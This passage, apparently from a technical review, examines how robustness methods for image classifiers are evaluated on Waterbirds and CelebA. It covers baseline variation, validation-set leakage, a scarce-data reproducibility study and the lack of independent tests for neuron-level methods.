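A higher WGA can also come with lower precision, the share of a model's predictions for a class that are right, which WGA doesn't measure. Across many models, Yang and colleagues found that worst-case precision tended to fall as WGA rose. With full access on CelebA, precision for the "blond" class was 76.4% under ERM and 61.5% under group DRO. The published averages imply that ERM misclassified about 740 dark-haired people in the test set as blond and group DRO about 1,600, while group DRO correctly classified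 roughly 48 more of the 180 blond men. This may be a good trade for a hair classifier, but the extra false positives could matter more in medical screening.

### Why the ERM baselines differ

The ERM scores for Waterbirds in the first table range from 57.3% to 74.9%. This 17.6-point spread is larger than the gains reported for six of the 13 methods, including FairDropout (8.7 points), PruSC (7.6) and the pruned-copy method (16.9). Idrissi and colleagues reached 85.5% with ERM after a wide search of settings, higher than the final scores of those three methods.

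Several choices affect the baseline:

- **Checkpoint.** Kumar trained to convergence, while Idrissi and colleagues picked the stopping point by worst-group validation accuracy.
- **Weight decay.** This is the usual name for a penalty on large weights. You and colleagues used none, and the very strong one that Sagawa and colleagues tried made ERM much worse.
- **Pretraining.** The images on which a network trained before it saw any Waterbirds picture can matter more than the method.
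- **Data fraction.** Zhang and colleagues trained on half of the usual images for their privacy attack, which probably contributed to their low ERM score of 34.3%.

To measure the effect of pretraining, Yang and colleagues trained ViT-B, a mid-sized vision transformer, on Waterbirds by ERM from six sets of starting weights. With group labels available, WGA was 39.6% from weights trained to match web images with captions, 51.2% from the standard ImageNet weights, and 82.7% from SWAG, a larger and more varied image collection. WGA after DFR on the same networks varied much less, between 75.5% and 90.2%. Starting weights can differ even among networks pretrained on ImageNet. The study by You and colleagues used the second version of a standard set of ImageNet weights, and a study that used the first would have a different baseline.

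Chance also adds to the spread in scores. The benchmark's 69.1% for ERM on Waterbirds is an average of three runs with a standard deviation of 4.7 points. In the pretraining experiment, a ResNet with ImageNet weights scored 76.5% with group labels available and 67.0% without. Better checkpoint selection may explain the difference, but one of the transformers scored higher without labels (45.2% against 39.6%), so it isn't safe to attribute a gap of this size to labels.

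It is therefore safer to compare each method with the ERM baseline in its own study than to compare final scores across studies, but only if the study trained that baseline itself. A gain over a copied baseline also includes the effect of any difference between the studies in pretraining, tuning or stopping rule. Zheng and colleagues, Wen and colleagues and Garg and colleagues took their ERM scores on these datasets from earlier papers. MARLA's ERM scores match the benchmark's to the decimal. The same two ERM scores, 72.6% and 47.2%, appear in the comparisons for JTT and NeuronTune and in one of the two for MAT.

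Kumar's comparison is cleaner because only the sampling differs. The ERM network, the network rebalanced by the blur test and the one rebalanced with true group labels share an architecture, starting weights, optimiser and number of epochs. The score with true labels also gives a ceiling, which makes the gain easier to judge than a headline figure alone would. However, Kumar ran the comparison only once, and the benchmark's standard deviation suggests that a repeat could differ by several points.

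### What the Waterbirds validation set gives away

The validation set is another reason label-free methods look so good on Waterbirds. Each class in it is split evenly between the two backgrounds, so a classifier that uses only the background would score 50%, compared with 95% in training. Average validation accuracy is therefore enough to reveal the shortcut without group labels.

Worst-class accuracy, the usual substitute when group labels are missing, benefits even more. Suppose a change in settings raises accuracy on waterbirds on land from 50% to 80% and affects nothing else. These birds make up half of the waterbirds in the validation set, so accuracy on the waterbird class rises by 15 points, which is easy to notice. On CelebA, men make up 6% of the blond people in the validation set, so the same improvement for blond men would raise accuracy on the blond class by 1.8 points, which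 a small drop for blond women could cancel.

The benchmark results support this. Yang and colleagues ran 17 algorithms both with and without group labels for validation. On Waterbirds, no algorithm's WGA differed by more than 0.7 points between the two settings. On CelebA, seven of the 17 lost more than eight points without the labels. The average loss over all their datasets was under two points, and Yang and colleagues suggest that validation labels may not be necessary with a good selection rule. That seems too optimistic for CelebA. On Waterbirds, the labels are unnecessary mainly because they had already been used to build the validation set.

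Methods that retrain on validation images gain the most, which helps explain why DFR does so well on Waterbirds without group labels. NeuronTune's best Waterbirds score also involves fitting the last layer to half of the validation set, so the method used no group labels but didn't learn from biased data alone.

A stricter test would give the validation set the same group proportions as the training set. About 14 of the 1,199 validation images would then show waterbirds on land, instead of 133, so the measured accuracy for that group would be noisy.

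### Scarce data and skewed validation images

Delzer and Bender designed their April 2026 reproducibility study around that situation. They argue that most evaluations overestimate robustness because researchers tune on validation sets with plenty of minority images, either collected by hand or drawn from a very large dataset. In medicine, where images are expensive and minority cases are rare, such a set may not exist. They therefore used a small dataset with a very strong spurious correlation, which they kept in the validation images.

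One of their tasks uses CelebA faces, but the label is whether the person is smiling. Every picture has a watermark in the corner, which is usually bold on smiling faces and faint on the others. Heatmaps show that the trained network relies on the watermark, sometimes so heavily that it ignores the mouth. For each dataset, they made one version in which the spurious feature is spread symmetrically over the classes and one in which it isn't.

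They tested five ways of correcting a network that had already learned the shortcut:

- Group DRO, which here continues from the biased network instead of training from the start.
- DFR.
- P-ClArC, which estimates the direction in the network's features that stands for the spurious attribute and removes it from every image.
- RR-ClArC, which estimates the same direction and fine-tunes the network with a penalty for being sensitive to it.
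- Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), which makes the smallest change to an image that flips the network's answer and adds such altered images to the training data.

If bolding the watermark changes the classifier's prediction from "not smiling" to "smiling", the altered picture is a new example of an unsmiling face with a bold watermark, which the training set lacks. CFKD can therefore create minority images without group labels.

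The three methods that use explanations of the network's behaviour (the two ClArC variants and CFKD) generally did better than group DRO and DFR. CFKD improved generalisation most consistently. Bender was also the lead author of the 2023 paper that introduced CFKD, so this comparison is not an independent test of it.

The set-up may also have put the two baselines at a disadvantage. Group DRO has little training loss left to reweight if it starts from a network that has already fitted its few minority images. With five images in the smallest group, DFR would have to fit a last layer with 2,048 inputs to 20 images. These are weaknesses when data are scarce, but they don't contradict the good results of both methods on the standard benchmarks.

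Delzer and Bender ran each method that needs group labels twice, once with the true labels and once with labels from Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy). SpRAy computes a heatmap for every image, showing which pixels contributed to the network's answer, and groups similar heatmaps into clusters. A person then inspects the clusters and decides which reflect the shortcut. SpRAy was least reliable for complex features and very small minority groups, where labels would have helped most.

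Choosing settings is unreliable with few minority images, even if every label is correct. Suppose one network gets 80% of a minority group right and another gets 60%, and the validation set has five images from that group. If the two results are independent, the worse network scores higher 14% of the time and ties 21% of the time. With 133 images, as in Waterbirds, the worse network would score higher about once in several thousand comparisons. A real search compares dozens of settings, so a poor one is more likely to score well by luck. Using WGA increases this risk because it depends on a single group, often the smallest.

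The tuned scores in the first table therefore describe what each method can do when somebody can measure minority accuracy well.

### A more recent set of baselines

Garg and colleagues compared their neural classification tree with eight baselines, sorted by their access to group labels. Group DRO, which uses group labels in training, scores 90.7% on Waterbirds and 89.3% on CelebA. DFR, which uses them only in validation, scores 92.1% and 86.9%. Among the methods that use no group labels, ExMap scores 92.5% and 84.4%, and GEORGE, which clusters a network's features and runs group DRO on the clusters, scores 76.2% and 53.7%. All the baseline scores for these two datasets come from earlier papers, so they can't confirm the older figures.

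They did run several of the competitors themselves on two other datasets, with the same search budget as for their own method. These were ISIC and a handwritten-digit dataset where the task is to tell whether a digit is below five, and where the digit 8 appears in training at a twentieth of its usual frequency. On the digits, JTT reached a WGA of 92.2%, the tree 93.7%, ExMap 96.7% and DFR 97.1%. An earlier paper reported 93.9% for ERM, so JTT and the tree did no better than ordinary training. On ISIC, they measured how well each network ranks malignant lesions above benign ones, where 1 is perfect. Among images without a coloured patch, ERM scored 0.922 and the tree 0.924.

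These two datasets may have weaker shortcuts. On coloured digits where 99.5% of the colours match the class, ERM's WGA was zero and the tree's was 72.9%. Large gains on Waterbirds and CelebA therefore may not carry over to data where ERM already does well.

Garg and colleagues also offer a way to choose settings without group labels. They treat the tree's branches as groups and pick the version with the highest accuracy on its worst branch. Across the network's states during training, the rank correlation between worst-branch accuracy and true WGA (1 means the same order) was 0.92 on CelebA and 0.87 on Waterbirds, but only 0.43 on the digits with the rare 8. This method works if the network's early mistakes fall mostly on minority images. Where ERM already classifies many of those images correctly, the branches no longer match the groups.

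### Methods without an independent test

None of these comparisons covers the neuron-level methods. None of the 20 algorithms in the 2023 benchmark by Yang and colleagues singles out neurons. P-ClArC, in the study by Delzer and Bender, comes closest to muting neurons, but it removes one direction spread over many of them. The baselines of Garg and colleagues rebalance, retrain or infer groups.

No independent benchmark appears to have tested FairDropout, PruSC, NeuronTune, fine-tuning against a pruned copy or the muting of autoencoder units. The evidence for each comes from the team that proposed it. FairDropout comes closest to an outside test, because Nanfack and Belilovsky ran it using the benchmark's code and data splits. A second team, Le and colleagues, has run DCWP, but they were proposing a competing method.

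Some older methods scored much lower when other researchers ran them. On Waterbirds, group DRO scored 91.4% in its original study but 78.6% in the benchmark of Yang and colleagues, even though the benchmark chose the model by its test accuracy. JTT fell from 86.7% to 71.0% with group labels for validation, while DFR fell only from 92.9% to 91.0%. The benchmark's 16 trials per algorithm may have been too few to find the strong regularisation that group DRO needs. A neuron-level method with a sensitive setting, such as the share of neurons that FairDropout reserves, could lose as much. A drop of 13 points would erase FairDropout's gain over ERM on Waterbirds and most of the pruned-copy method's gain.
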